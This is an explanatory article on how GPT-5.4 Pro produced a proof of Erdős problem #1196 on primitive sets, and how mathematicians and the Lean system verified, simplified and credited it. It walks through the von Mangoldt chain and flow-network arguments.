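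The published conversation contains a single prompt and a single answer. It doesn't show whether Price had tried #1196 before in other conversations. The only evidence on that is his own account in the discussion thread, where he called the result a one-shot "(supposed) solution". His account is plausible, since most of Arb Research's runs also ended in a claimed proof. The conversation also doesn't show how many other problems he had tried with the same prompt and abandoned. It is good evidence of what the model did with this problem, but not of how often such attempts succeed.

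### The paper and the model's own check

Price told Scientific American that the model's answer "looked like a right solution". He couldn't judge the mathematics, so he can only have meant that the model had returned a complete argument presented as a proof.

GPT-5.4 Pro then turned the argument into a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. The Decoder reports that this took another 30 minutes, for a total of about 110. The 30-minute figure is less certain than the earlier 80 minutes, because The Decoder gives both as reported and only the 80 minutes also appears in the part of the conversation that readers have copied. Writing the paper presumably took at least one more request, so "single prompt" fairly describes how Price got the proof but may not cover how he got the paper that other people read.

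The model wrote up the proof as a LaTeX paper, which made it easier to share because anyone could open the file on Overleaf, a website for editing LaTeX documents. The format didn't make the proof more likely to be correct, since a flawed argument can look just as professional in LaTeX.

Price had the proof checked the way he and Barreto usually did. He told More or Less that he gave the solution to "another version of the model" and asked it to verify it. He probably meant a new conversation, where the model would see the proof without the reasoning behind it. It replied that it essentially could not find any errors. Price was used to repeating this step, but by his account the first proof of #1196 passed.

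This result was encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Most of the Aletheia responses that mathematicians graded were fundamentally flawed, even though they had passed an automatic check. Aletheia used a different model and a different checker, so its failure rate doesn't carry over directly to GPT-5.4 Pro. But it does show that an AI's approval made a proof worth reading without yet being enough to establish that the proof was correct.

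### Barreto and Lichtman

Price turned to Barreto. Scientific American reports that when Barreto read the message, he realised they had something special and contacted experts, who quickly took notice.

Barreto was well placed to read the argument. He had months of practice reading this kind of output, and the proof uses nothing more advanced than Mertens' estimates and basic probability. Both are within reach of a second-year mathematics student. His later contributions suggest he understood the method well. Alexeev and colleagues credit him and Will Sawin with independently finding an exact formula for a version of the weight 1/(a log a) that fits the model's random process perfectly.

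It was harder for him to judge whether the proof was new, as his mistake over #333 had shown. Recognising a new argument about primitive sets requires knowing what people have already tried. Barreto later wrote in the discussion thread that the model's use of a Markov chain (a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now) was a creative step that human mathematicians had overlooked for years. He was right, but at the time the claim needed support from someone who knew the field, especially since he was about to join OpenAI.

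Lichtman, who had proved the best bound on the problem, was the obvious choice. According to More or Less, Barreto emailed him the solution, and Lichtman found it when he woke up. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026) also describes the email as unexpected. Neither account gives the day it arrived. Afternoon in England is morning in California, where Lichtman works, so he could have read it on 13 April or the following day.

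The message said that an amateur had run GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem and thought the result could be a solution. Lichtman recalled being "immediately very skeptical", and he found the text raw and unstructured. His scepticism was reasonable, because only one or two in a hundred recorded AI attempts on Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on easier problems than this one. But after reading for about an hour, he was convinced that the proof was correct.

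The BBC's account is more detailed than Scientific American's, and the two agree. The description of Price's part still relies on his own memory, but Lichtman independently confirms that he received the solution by email and that the sender presented it only as a candidate. Scientific American mentions "experts," but Lichtman is the only one either account names as a direct recipient of the proof. Others, including Tao, discussed it on Bloom's site.

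### The first posting

Scientific American reports that Price posted the solution on Bloom's site himself. It is unclear from the accounts whether he did so before or after Lichtman read the proof. His phrase "(supposed) solution" suggests that he was still waiting for a verdict, or at least that he had learned from #333 to be careful.

News of the result spread before anyone had finished checking it by computer. The Decoder reported that the model had "apparently" solved the problem and that formal verification was under way. Barreto also arranged the verification, using software from the startup Math, Inc.

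The conversation with the model seems to have become public only after readers of the thread already had the proof. Tao remarked that it would be interesting to publish the model's reasoning, to see how many nearby approaches it had tried and rejected, and a contributor replied with a link to the conversation.

Bloom's page now marks the problem as proved and records that it "was solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)". Price also co-wrote the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, which has eight authors and lists no university or company for him.

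## The proof the model found

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof relies on a random process that starts from a number and keeps dividing it by one of its factors until it reaches 1. Alexeev and colleagues present the argument in about a page, plus two estimates for sums over primes. They wrote this version themselves, using the model's output as a starting point. It is much clearer than the original, but the choice of random process came from the model.

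### A chain meets a primitive set at most once

A divisibility chain is a sequence of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. Any divisibility chain, including the Mertens chain, contains at most one member of a primitive set.

Suppose that a random process produces the chain, and let A be a primitive set. The chain always contains at most one member of A, so the average number it contains is at most 1. This average equals the sum, over all members a of A, of the probability that the chain passes through a, so these hitting probabilities add up to at most 1.

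So one good random process is enough to answer a question about every primitive set. If a process passes through every large number n with probability at least 1/(n log n), the Erdős sum of any primitive set of large numbers is at most 1. If it passes through some of those numbers with only 1/1.781 of that probability, the bound is 1.781.

The LYM inequality, named after Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin, is a well-known result of this kind in combinatorics. It is usually stated for subsets of a finite set, but it works equally well for divisors. For example, a process can start at 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and repeatedly divide by one of the remaining primes, each with the same probability. After one step it is at 30, 42, 70 or 105, with probability 1/4 each; after two, at 6, 10, 14, 15, 21 or 35, with probability 1/6 each; and after three, at 2, 3, 5 or 7, with probability 1/4 each. Every divisor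 of 210 thus has a hitting probability of at least 1/6. Since the probabilities for a primitive set add up to at most 1, a primitive set of divisors of 210 has at most six members, and the six products of two primes reach this limit. Lubell published a one-page proof along these lines in 1966, and Alexeev and colleagues describe their arguments as generalisations of his.

A Markov chain gives a suitable process for the weight 1/(n log n), although it isn't obvious that one exists. In his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao uses linear programming duality and a theorem of Stanley's to prove that if the Erdős sum of every primitive set in some range is at most M, then some random choice of chains proves that bound. So if the conjecture was true, it had to have a proof of this type. But Tao's result doesn't show how to construct the chains, and they could have been far too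 complicated to write down.

### The von Mangoldt chain

The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For example, Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) are all log 2, while Λ(6) is 0 because 6 has two different prime factors.

If one adds up Λ(q) over all the divisors q of a number n, the result is log n. The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and only 2, 3 and 4 are prime powers, so the sum is

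log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log(2 × 3 × 2) = log 12,

or 0.693 + 1.099 + 0.693 = 2.485. The same thing happens for every n. If a prime p divides n exactly three times, then p, p² and p³ are all divisors of n, and each contributes log p. The identity is just the prime factorisation of n in logarithms.

Since the values add up to log n, dividing them by log n gives probabilities. The von Mangoldt chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, and stops at 1. From 12 it has three possible moves:

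| Divide 12 by | Λ(q) | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 6 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 4 | 0.442 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 3 | 0.279 |

From 6, the chain moves to 3 with probability log 2/log 6 = 0.387 and to 2 with probability 0.613. From 4 it moves to 2 or straight to 1, each with probability 1/2. From 2 or 3 it can only move to 1.

This is enough to test the principle on the primitive set {2, 3}. The chain can reach 2 through 6 or through 4, with probability 0.279 × 0.613 + 0.442 × 0.5 = 0.392. It can reach 3 directly or through 6, with probability 0.279 + 0.279 × 0.387 = 0.387. The total is 0.779, which is below 1, as it should be.

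The missing 0.221 is the probability of the path 12, 4, 1, where the chain divides 4 by 4 in one step and jumps over the set {2, 3}. The principle still holds, because it only requires that the chain never meets the set twice. Jumps lose some probability, and the proofs of several other theorems in the paper need a modified chain that prevents them. They do no harm for #1196, because a large number usually has few repeated prime factors and those are small.

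### Choosing where to start

A chain that starts at 12 only visits divisors of 12, but the conjecture is about all the numbers from x upwards. Alexeev and colleagues therefore start the process at many numbers at once. They place a starting mass b(n) on each number n, and a share Λ(q)/log n of the total mass at n moves down to n/q. The starting masses need not add up to 1. Each bit of mass still follows a divisibility chain and passes through at most one member of A, so the total mass passing through A is at most the total starting mass.

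We can assume that all the members of A lie between x and some larger number X, because the final bound does not depend on X and the Erdős sum of an infinite set is the limit of the sums over its finite parts. We want to choose the starting masses so that a mass of exactly 1/(n log n) passes through every n between x and X. The total mass passing through the members of A is then f(A), which is at most the total starting mass.

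One can choose the masses b(n) in order, starting at n = X and working down. If n is greater than X/2, its next multiple is above X, so no mass arrives and b(n) has to be the full 1/(n log n). For smaller n, some mass arrives from multiples of n, and b(n) makes up the difference. For example, take X = 20 and n = 10. The target is 1/(10 log 10) = 0.04343. The mass passing through 20 is 1/(20 log 20) = 0.01669, and a share log 2/log 20 = 0.2314 of it moves to 10. So 0.00386 arrives, and b(10) is 0.03957.

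In general, the mass arriving at n from nq is the mass at nq times the probability of dividing by q:

1/(nq log(nq)) × Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)),

where log² stands for the square of the logarithm. The starting mass for each n between x and X is therefore

b(n) = 1/(n log n) − Σ Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)),

with the sum over all q from 2 to X/n. Numbers outside this range get no starting mass. If the mass passing through every number above n is right, this formula makes it right for n too, so by working down from X one gets 1/(n log n) for every n as far as x.

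### Why the starting masses are not negative

The formula is useful only if b(n) is never negative, since one cannot start with a negative amount of mass and still claim that each bit meets A at most once. A negative b(n) would mean that more than 1/(n log n) arrives at n from its multiples. After multiplying by n, the condition to check is

Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≤ 1/log n,

where q may now be as large as one likes. Mathematicians call the weight 1/(n log n) sub-invariant for the chain when this holds. (Tao's post prints the general definition of sub-invariance with the inequality the wrong way round. The paper has it correctly.)

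Mertens' theorem on the sum of (log p)/p shows that the two sides differ by at most a constant times 1/log² n, but it doesn't determine the sign of the difference, which the proof depends on.

The paper instead compares the left-hand side with a simpler sum. Replace the irregular weights Λ(q)/q by the weight log 2 on each power of 2. This never lowers the total:

Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≤ log 2/log²(2n) + log 2/log²(4n) + log 2/log²(8n) + …

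Now write n as 2^y, so that log(2^j n) is (y + j) log 2. The right-hand side, as a fraction of the permitted 1/log n, becomes

y/(y + 1)² + y/(y + 2)² + y/(y + 3)² + …

Each 1/(y + j)² is less than the area under the curve 1/t² between y + j − 1/2 and y + j + 1/2, because the curve bends upwards. The areas add up to 1/(y + 1/2), so the fraction is at most y/(y + 1/2), which is less than 1. For n = 10, y is 3.32 and at most 87 per cent of the target can come from multiples, however large X is. For n = 1,000,000, the bound is 97.6 per cent.

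It remains to justify the comparison with powers of 2. Since 1/log² a equals the integral of u a^(−u) over all positive u, the comparison follows from the inequality

Σ Λ(q)/q^s ≤ log 2/(2^(s−1) − 1) for every s > 1.

This in turn holds exactly when the alternating sum 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + … never decreases as s grows. The sum is log 2 (about 0.693) at s = 1 and about 0.822 at s = 2, and it approaches 1 as s tends to infinity.

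Mathematicians have several proofs of this. In the paper's proof, the alternating sum is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−X)), where X is a random quantity with a gamma distribution of shape s. Adding a suitable independent positive amount to X gives a gamma distribution with a larger shape and increases 1/(1 + e^(−X)).

### Adding up the starting mass

The total starting mass seems easier to compute from how the mass moves than from the formula for b(n). All the mass starts at x or above, moves only downwards and ends at 1, so each bit of it makes exactly one step from a number that is at least x to a number below x. The total starting mass therefore equals the total mass that makes such a step.

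Let n be the number below x where the mass lands, and nq the number it comes from. The amount is Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)), as before, but now n is less than x and nq is at least x. If one ignores the upper limit X, which can only make the total larger, the starting mass is at most

Σ (1/n) × [ Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ],

where the outer sum runs over n below x and the inner sum over q from x/n upwards.

Mertens' theorem deals with the inner sum. It holds for Λ(q)/q as well as for (log p)/p, so the values for q up to t add up to log t plus a bounded error. Since log t is the integral of 1/t, one can replace the sum by an integral, from t = x/n to infinity, of

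1/(t log²(nt)).

This is the derivative of −1/log(nt), so the integral is 1/log(n × x/n) = 1/log x, which does not depend on n. The replacement introduces only a small error. Since 1/log²(nt) starts at 1/log² x and only decreases, the bounded error in Mertens' theorem contributes at most a constant times 1/log² x.

So about 1/(n log x) of the mass lands on each n below x. The sum of 1/n over these n is log x plus a bounded amount, and the total starting mass is at most

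(log x + O(1)) × (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x).

Since f(A) is at most the total starting mass, this proves the conjecture.

When x is a million, the sum of 1/n up to x is 14.39 and log x is 13.82, so the main part of the bound is 1.042. The excess of 0.042 is γ/log x, where γ = 0.577… is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Alexeev and colleagues report that Nat Sothanaphan, using GPT, analysed a variant of the argument and obtained 1 + γ/log x plus an error of order 1/log² x. The best possible bound may be much closer to 1, as the sum is for the numbers with exactly k prime factors, and nobody has found primitive sets of large numbers whose sums exceed 1 by anything close to γ/log x. Alexeev and colleagues suspect that the von Mangoldt chain is not the best way to close this gap, because it jumps over sets.

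If every member of A is odd, the last step gives a bound of 1/2 instead of 1. All the divisors of an odd number are odd, so the process can run on odd numbers alone, and the sum of 1/n over odd n below x is only about half of log x.

### Where the factor of 1.781 goes

Erdős's 1935 argument fits the same pattern, but it uses the Mertens chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor, instead of the von Mangoldt chain. The Mertens chain goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1, a path that the von Mangoldt chain takes with probability 0.221. From 3027 = 3 × 1009, the Mertens chain always moves to 3, while the von Mangoldt chain moves to 3 with probability 0.863 and to 1009 with probability 0.137.

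The method above fails for the Mertens chain because some starting masses would be negative. The chain sends too much mass to numbers with small prime factors and too little to primes. For n = 1024, if the target mass 1/(m log m) passes through every larger number m, then the multiples 2n, 3n, 5n and 7n send all their mass to n, and this is already 1.016 times the target for n. Multiples of n by larger primes add to the excess. If n is a large prime, it receives mass only from its multiples by primes at least as large as n, and they deliver about 69 per cent of the target.

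The paper simplifies the comparison by running both chains upwards from 1. Reversing a Markov chain requires an invariant weight, meaning that the mass arriving at each number from its multiples equals that number's weight. The reversed chain multiplies by random factors instead of dividing, with probabilities chosen so that the same mass moves between any two numbers as before. It starts at 1 with probability 1, so the probabilities of hitting the members of any primitive set again add up to at most 1.

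For the upward Mertens chain, the probability of passing through n is the density of the family of multiples that Erdős attached to n, or about 1/(e^γ n log P(n)) when the largest prime factor P(n) is large. For the upward von Mangoldt chain it is the exact weight that Barreto and Sawin found, which is

(1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)) / (n log n).

The method needs 1/(n log n). Here is how the two chains compare with that requirement when n is very large:

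| Largest prime factor of n | Mertens chain: probability as a multiple of 1/(n log n) | Von Mangoldt chain: the same |
|---|---|---|
| n itself | 0.56 | 1 |
| about the square root of n | 1.12 | 1 |
| about the fourth root of n | 2.25 | 1 |

A bound that holds for every primitive set depends on the smallest of these multiples. For the Mertens chain, the smallest is about 0.56, and dividing 1 by it gives a factor of e^γ, about 1.781. The chain visits numbers with only moderate prime factors more often than necessary, and since the total is fixed, it visits primes and near-primes too rarely. How often the von Mangoldt chain visits a number n depends only on the size of n, at least for large n, so the factor disappears.

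The Mertens chain cannot give a bound below 1.781. It goes from 6 to 2 and never to 3, so it never visits both members of a set such as {3, 6}. Its bound therefore also covers the wider kind of set for which Lichtman had shown that 1.781 is the true limit. The von Mangoldt chain moves from 6 to 3 with probability 0.387, so an argument based on it has to use the fact that 3 divides 6.

According to a contributor to the discussion on Bloom's site, this rule differs from other random rules for dividing because the arriving mass, Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)), depends on n only through its size, not its prime factors. So a weight that depends only on size, such as 1/(n log n), can reproduce itself from one step to the next.

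A chain could instead divide only by single primes, choosing p with probability log p/log n for each time p divides n. This chain has the advantage of never jumping over the numbers with exactly k prime factors, but its probability of moving from np to n depends on how many times p already divides n. Barreto found an explicit invariant weight for it, which is smaller than 1/(n log n) by a factor of 2 for every prime that divides n exactly twice, 6 for every prime that divides it exactly three times, and so on. Tao noted that such a weight does not immediately solve #1196. The chain has other invariant weights, and one of them is probably close to 1/(n log n), but it may have no usable formula.

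### How the model's own text differed

GPT-5.4 Pro presented the argument differently. In his post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao credits the AI-assisted proofs with the key innovation, the switch to the von Mangoldt chain, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". In the discussion on Bloom's site, he called the von Mangoldt process a prominent feature of the original run, but complained that AI-generated proofs such as this one cover routine steps at length and don't emphasize their most novel parts.

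Nature reports that the model worked in the language in which the problem was posed and that, according to Tao, its solution linked numbers and probability only implicitly. This is compatible with his other remarks, since one can treat the ratios Λ(q)/log n as weights in a sum over divisors and check every inequality without mentioning probability. The argument becomes short and easy to reuse once a reader notices that the weights are the transition probabilities of a Markov chain.

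The model's text probably also lacked the exact comparison with powers of 2. Alexeev and colleagues credit people with suggesting it, in connection with another theorem in the paper. A proof of #1196 doesn't need it, because Mertens' theorem limits any excess mass arriving at n to a constant times 1/(n log² n). These excesses sum to at most a constant times 1/log x over all n ≥ x, which the theorem's error term can absorb.

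Lichtman judged the writing more harshly than Tao did. A reader in pr337h4m's discussion quotes him from Scientific American as saying the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant.

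## How the proof was verified and rewritten

Lichtman disliked the model's writing but admired the argument. Once his first doubts were gone, he wrote online that the proof came from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the best proof of every theorem. When he mentioned this to Bloom, Bloom suggested that it was perhaps the first Book proof from an AI.

Lichtman also compared the proof to a new chess opening that people had overlooked because of taste and convention. In the discussion on Bloom's site, he described his own plan, with its k-dimensional integrals, as a "Gordian knot" and said it was satisfying to see the new approach cut it.

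### Getting the idea out of the text

The experts who interpreted the raw output at first described its main idea differently. Barreto thought it was the Markov chain. Lichtman thought people had been too quick to translate the problem into probability, and that the model had succeeded by staying with the von Mangoldt function and ordinary sums. Both readings were possible because the model's text left the link with probability implicit.

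Lichtman and Tao had a shorter version of the proof a little more than a week after Price posted it. Meanwhile, other people had worked on the method in public. Barreto and Sawin found a formula for the von Mangoldt chain's exact weight, and George Lowther proved that such a weight exists, as Tao had conjectured. Lichtman pointed out that the Mertens chain was implicit in Erdős's 1935 argument, which connected the new proof to earlier work on the subject.

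Most AI solutions to Erdős problems had reused known techniques. Castelvecchi singles out #1196 as a case where mathematicians began to see "glimpses of original 'thought'".

### The Lean check

One careful reader can still miss an error, particularly in a badly written text. The startup Math Inc. therefore used its AI system, Gauss, to translate the proof into Lean.

Gauss turns arguments written for people into Lean code, a task known as autoformalisation. It had done much larger jobs than the short proof of #1196. For a proof about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, it produced around 120,000 lines of code. Math Inc.'s Poiroux told Scientific American, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". Dahme's *Why We Invested in Math Inc* says that Gauss formalised that proof and its 8-dimensional counterpart in three weeks, in about 200,000 lines altogether, with no humans involved.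 The claim that no humans were involved in either may be too generous, since Dahme's firm has invested in Math Inc. and Poiroux was talking only about the 24-dimensional case.

A Lean file contains a formal statement of a theorem and its proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the steps, and any failed attempts by Gauss would not affect the validity of a proof that passed.

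Two of the challenges for large-scale autoformalisation listed in slides from the Topos Institute (2026) still need attention. One is "ensuring the proof proves". Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning, and a file can also introduce its own axioms. This is easy to check because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

The other is whether the formal statement is the same as the original one, which a person has to check by reading it. Google DeepMind has published its own formal version of the question on Bloom's page, separate from Math Inc.'s file, and it shows what the reader has to look for. In words, the statement is that there is a function o(x), tending to zero as x grows, such that for every x above 0 and every primitive set A of numbers that are at least x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over a in A is less than 1 + o(x).

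The order of the phrases is essential. If the statement said instead that for every primitive set A there is such a function, the function could depend on A. It could be enormous up to the smallest member of A and zero from there on, and the inequality would hold because A does not lie above any x larger than that member. This version follows at once from the finiteness of the sum, which Erdős proved in 1935. The two statements differ only in the order of a few symbols, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

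Lean's mathematical library also follows conventions that a newcomer would not guess, assigning the value 0 both to an infinite sum that does not converge and to 1 divided by 0. A primitive set whose sum grew without limit would therefore satisfy the formal inequality, but no such set exists, again by Erdős's theorem, so the first convention does not affect the result. DeepMind's version allows the set {1}, which is also harmless because its only term, 1 divided by 0, counts as 0.

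Alexeev and colleagues describe Math Inc.'s Lean file as a formalisation of "a version of our proof". The file therefore establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not verify every line that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote in April, and it would not reveal a small, easily repaired slip in the original. The best evidence that the model's own argument was sound is still that Lichtman read it and was convinced.

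Bloom's page now has the label "proved (Lean)". Math Inc. has put the file online, so anyone with the right version of Lean can rerun the check.

### The proof as a flow

The paper also contains a version of the proof that uses no random process. Tao had helped recast the argument in terms of flow networks, which are diagrams of junctions and pipes with a fixed amount flowing through each pipe.

Every whole number is a junction. For each n and each prime power q, a pipe runs from nq down to n and carries

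Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

This is the mass that moved from nq to n in the random version. The pipes that leave n run to n/q for each prime power q that divides n, and each carries Λ(q)/(n log² n). Since the values of Λ(q) add up to log n, the total outflow from n is exactly 1/(n log n). For example, the pipes from 10 carry 0.0131 to 5 and 0.0304 to 2, for a total of about 0.0434.

The pipes into n come from 2n, 3n, 4n, 5n, 7n and so on. By Mertens' theorem, the total inflow is also 1/(n log n), with an error of at most a constant times 1/(n log² n), so inflow and outflow nearly balance at every large n. When n is a million, the inflow is about 96 per cent of the outflow.

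For a primitive set A whose members are all at least x, we can define a region of the network containing every number that is at least x and divides a member of A. If A is {12, 20} and x is 4, the region is {4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 20}.

The discrete divergence theorem comes from adding up inflow minus outflow over all the numbers in the region. The flow through the pipe from 12 to 6 counts once as outflow from 12 and once as inflow to 6, so it cancels, as does the flow through every other pipe with both ends inside. The total is therefore the flow that enters the region from outside minus the flow that leaves it. The imbalances at all the numbers from x upwards add up to at most a constant times 1/log x, so the flow in and the flow out differ by no more than that.

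The pipes into 12, a member of A, start at 24, 36, 48, 60 and so on. None of these numbers can be in the region. If one were, it would divide a member of A, and so would 12, which is impossible in a primitive set. So all the flow into each member of A comes from outside the region. This flow totals f(A), up to an error of order 1/log x, and the flow into the rest of the region can only add to it.

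The flow out is simpler still. A pipe that leaves the region runs from some n to n/q. Since n divides a member of A, so does n/q, and the only way it can be outside the region is to be smaller than x. All the outgoing flow therefore crosses the line at x. The total flow across that line, from every number above it, is at most 1 + O(1/log x), by the same calculation that gave the total starting mass in the random version. Hence

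f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

A contributor to the discussion on Bloom's site pointed out that this version makes it easier to see how the proof uses the primitive assumption and the von Mangoldt function. The assumption that A is primitive is used only once, to keep the multiples of each member out of the region. The von Mangoldt function serves two purposes: it makes the outflow exact at every number, and through Mertens' theorem it gives the right total at the boundary. One can add that the constant 1 is now simply the capacity of the line at x, which does not depend on the choice of A. The proof also needs no starting masses, so it does not have to show that they are nonnegative.

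The paper then gives a more general "cut-capacity inequality". If the weight is sub-invariant for the chain, then for any set S of numbers, the total weight of the members of A in S is at most the flow out of S. Taking S to be all the numbers from x upwards gives #1196 again.

Tao writes in his post on the paper that Alexeev and colleagues nevertheless built the presentation around Markov chains, because these are also natural and might adapt better to further problems. Alexeev chose the flow language when he formalised some of the paper's other results in Lean. He may have found it easier because adding up flows requires no probability theory.

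### How new, and how hard

Tao's account of the model's contribution changed while this work went on. In his first assessment, quoted by The Decoder, he emphasized a connection between the anatomy of integers (the study of how whole numbers break up into primes) and the theory of Markov processes. He thought this would be "a meaningful contribution" well beyond the one problem. The Decoder called the connection previously undescribed. Tao was more careful, saying that the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently" brought out a tighter connection than anyone had made explicit, and that older work contained hints of it.

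Those hints seemed more significant once people had recognised the Mertens chain in the older proofs. The remaining novelty was the choice of a different chain and what could be built on it. By his 4 May blog post, Tao was describing flow networks as a closely related way to see the same arguments. He had also begun to credit both AI and people, writing that the AI proofs "together with subsequent human analysis" had uncovered a continuous-time version of the von Mangoldt chain, which came out of the discussion on Bloom's site.

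He also came to think that the problem had been easier than its reputation suggested. He told Scientific American that everyone who worked on it had begun with the same standard moves and had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He suspected "some kind of mental block". But Lichtman, who had discussed the problem over the years with several leading number theorists, argued that the proof looks compact only in hindsight, because many similar variations of its construction do not work.

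Lichtman is right that a short proof can be hard to find, and a specialist's seven years of failure is some evidence of that. But most of Arb Research's repeat runs also ended in a claimed proof, which is more likely if the problem is tractable for anyone who starts in the right place. The two views are close, because a problem is still hard for experts if they all start in the wrong place. Tao was cautious about how much the discovery would matter in the long run, saying "the jury is still out".

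### Generating, verifying and digesting

Tao's post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues separates solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting a proof means turning it into a coherent account that relates it to earlier work and to what might come next. A mathematician working alone does all three more or less at once and might not notice the boundaries between them. For #1196, different people and programs did the three parts, which took very different amounts of time.

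GPT-5.4 Pro generated the proof. Price chose the problem, wrote the prompt and started the verification, but contributed none of the mathematics. Barreto and Lichtman continued the verification by reading the proof, and Gauss made the result certain.

Tao thinks AI made the first two steps extremely rapid, but that the third, digestion, still needed "expert human attention". The first version of the paper came three weeks after Price's session. The authors released it early because of public interest and called it a work in progress. The model's own LaTeX paper had the form of a digested proof but left the main idea for others to bring out. In the discussion on Bloom's site, Tao tentatively suggested that current models explain existing human accounts well but are still weak at building a coherent new one.

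Alexeev and colleagues also used ChatGPT to find references, proofread the text and write code for several of the pictures. Five of the paper's remarks, including the cut-capacity inequality, grew out of comments that GPT suggested. The authors discarded several other suggestions, and it took expertise to tell which ones were useful.

After the paper appeared, a reader asked ChatGPT to draw a poster of the result and posted it on Bloom's site. Another contributor, with help from a similar model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, found that the poster had the steps of the downward chain wrong and gave an incorrect rule for the upward one. ChatGPT made these mistakes about the proof's central object even though it had a finished human account to work from.

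Wouter van Doorn, the amateur who had worked on #205, told Quanta Magazine what he does when he gets an idea from a language model: "I digest it, try to understand it, simplify it, and generalize it". He thinks his resulting proofs are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's.

### Credit and affiliations

The paper lists its eight authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who contributed most. GPT-5.4 Pro is not among them. The acknowledgements credit the model with the initial proof of the theorem and the human authors with the final version. They also thank Bloom, on whose site many of the key ideas first appeared. By contrast, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, the original paper named only "OpenAI" as its author, according to Quanta Magazine.

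Several of the authors have ties to companies with an interest in the result.

| Author | Affiliation in the paper | Other tie |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Alexeev | OpenAI | |
| Kevin Barreto | University of Cambridge | Said in April that he would soon join OpenAI |
| Yanyang Li | Southeast University, Nanjing | |
| Jared Duker Lichtman | Stanford University | Member of Math Inc.'s team, according to Dahme |
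| Liam Price | None | An AI researcher paid for his ChatGPT subscription |
| Jibran Iqbal Shah | University of Toronto | |
| Quanyu Tang | Xi'an Jiaotong University | |
| Terence Tao | University of California, Los Angeles | Works with Math Inc., according to Dahme |

Lichtman probably does have a tie to Math Inc. Dahme, an investor, names him as part of the company's team, directly after the chief executive, and is unlikely to have made up a team member. But Dahme does not describe his role, and the paper gives only Stanford as his affiliation. His university profile, Stanford HAI's *Jared Duker Lichtman*, doesn't mention the company either. It lists him as an assistant professor, while Dahme calls him a postdoctoral fellow, so Dahme's information may be out of date.

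These ties don't put the theorem in doubt, because outsiders can read Math Inc.'s formal statement and run the file themselves. The conversation is also public, so the claim that the model worked alone doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI. The ties matter more when judging the praise. Barreto was about to join OpenAI when he called its model creative. Lichtman and Tao have no known tie to OpenAI and agreed with him that the approach was new, but a company that sells checks of AI-written proofs also benefits when such proofs look important. Lichtman also had a reason to be grudging, since he had worked on the problem for seven years and the model solved it first.

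## Where the idea came from and what the prompt contributed

Price's prompt contained no mathematics apart from the question, so the idea of the proof came from GPT-5.4 Pro. It is harder to establish how the model arrived at the idea, because the published reasoning summary leaves out the most important step. It is also hard to establish whether the 50 words around the question made any difference.

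### What the reasoning summary contains

Tao read the summary after a contributor posted the link in the discussion on Bloom's site. He found that the model had chosen the strategy of the finished proof early, which is to build a random divisibility chain that passes through every number with high enough probability. About halfway through, it seemed to abandon this strategy, trying quite different directions and beginning to search for counterexamples. It later returned to random chains, but with weights closer to those of the Mertens chain than to the ones that solve the problem.

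The Mertens weights give only the old bound of 1.781. The von Mangoldt function is prominent in the model's answer but never appears in the summary. So the summary documents the use of random chains but not the choice of probabilities, which was the new part. Mathematicians have used random chains for problems like this since Lubell's 1966 proof, and a model trained on mathematical writing could easily have learned the technique.

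Tao also wanted to know why the model kept the von Mangoldt idea when it dropped so many others. Solving a problem requires telling the workable idea from the bad ones, and he found that this filtering was largely missing from the summary too. He called the process chaotic, but added that the early stages of a human mathematician's work would probably look much the same.

The missing steps may be in the hidden text, since a summary can easily omit a formula that takes up only one line. One contributor thought OpenAI was unlikely to release the full version because competitors could use it to train their own models.

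### Questioning the model afterwards

On 17 April, four days after Price's session, a computer scientist who follows language models continued the published conversation and asked GPT-5.4 Pro to trace where each part of its solution had come from. A second model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote the questions. The computer scientist called this a "provenance audit". Tao found the log "somewhat helpful, but still inconclusive" on the points he cared about most.

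The contributor then had GPT-5.4 Thinking prepare a second round of questions, based on Tao's comments, and summarise the answers. According to the summary, the second round did not establish when the von Mangoldt idea first appeared or when it became clear that it would work, but it did produce an explanation of why the model had kept the idea. According to this explanation, the successful approach had as many defects as the others, but they were "more repairable". Each doubt about it turned into a small check that succeeded. A rival approach, which sorted numbers by their smallest prime factor, kept running into the same error however the model modified it.

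This account is weak evidence of what happened on 13 April, though it is plausible and mathematicians describe their own work in similar terms. The model could see the finished proof when it answered, and most of the checks it listed are steps of that proof: the chain meets the set at most once, the mass at each number follows from the mass at its multiples, and the total starting mass is under control. Anyone who had read the proof could have listed them. The failed approach based on smallest prime factors is more informative because it isn't in the proof, but the model could have invented that too.

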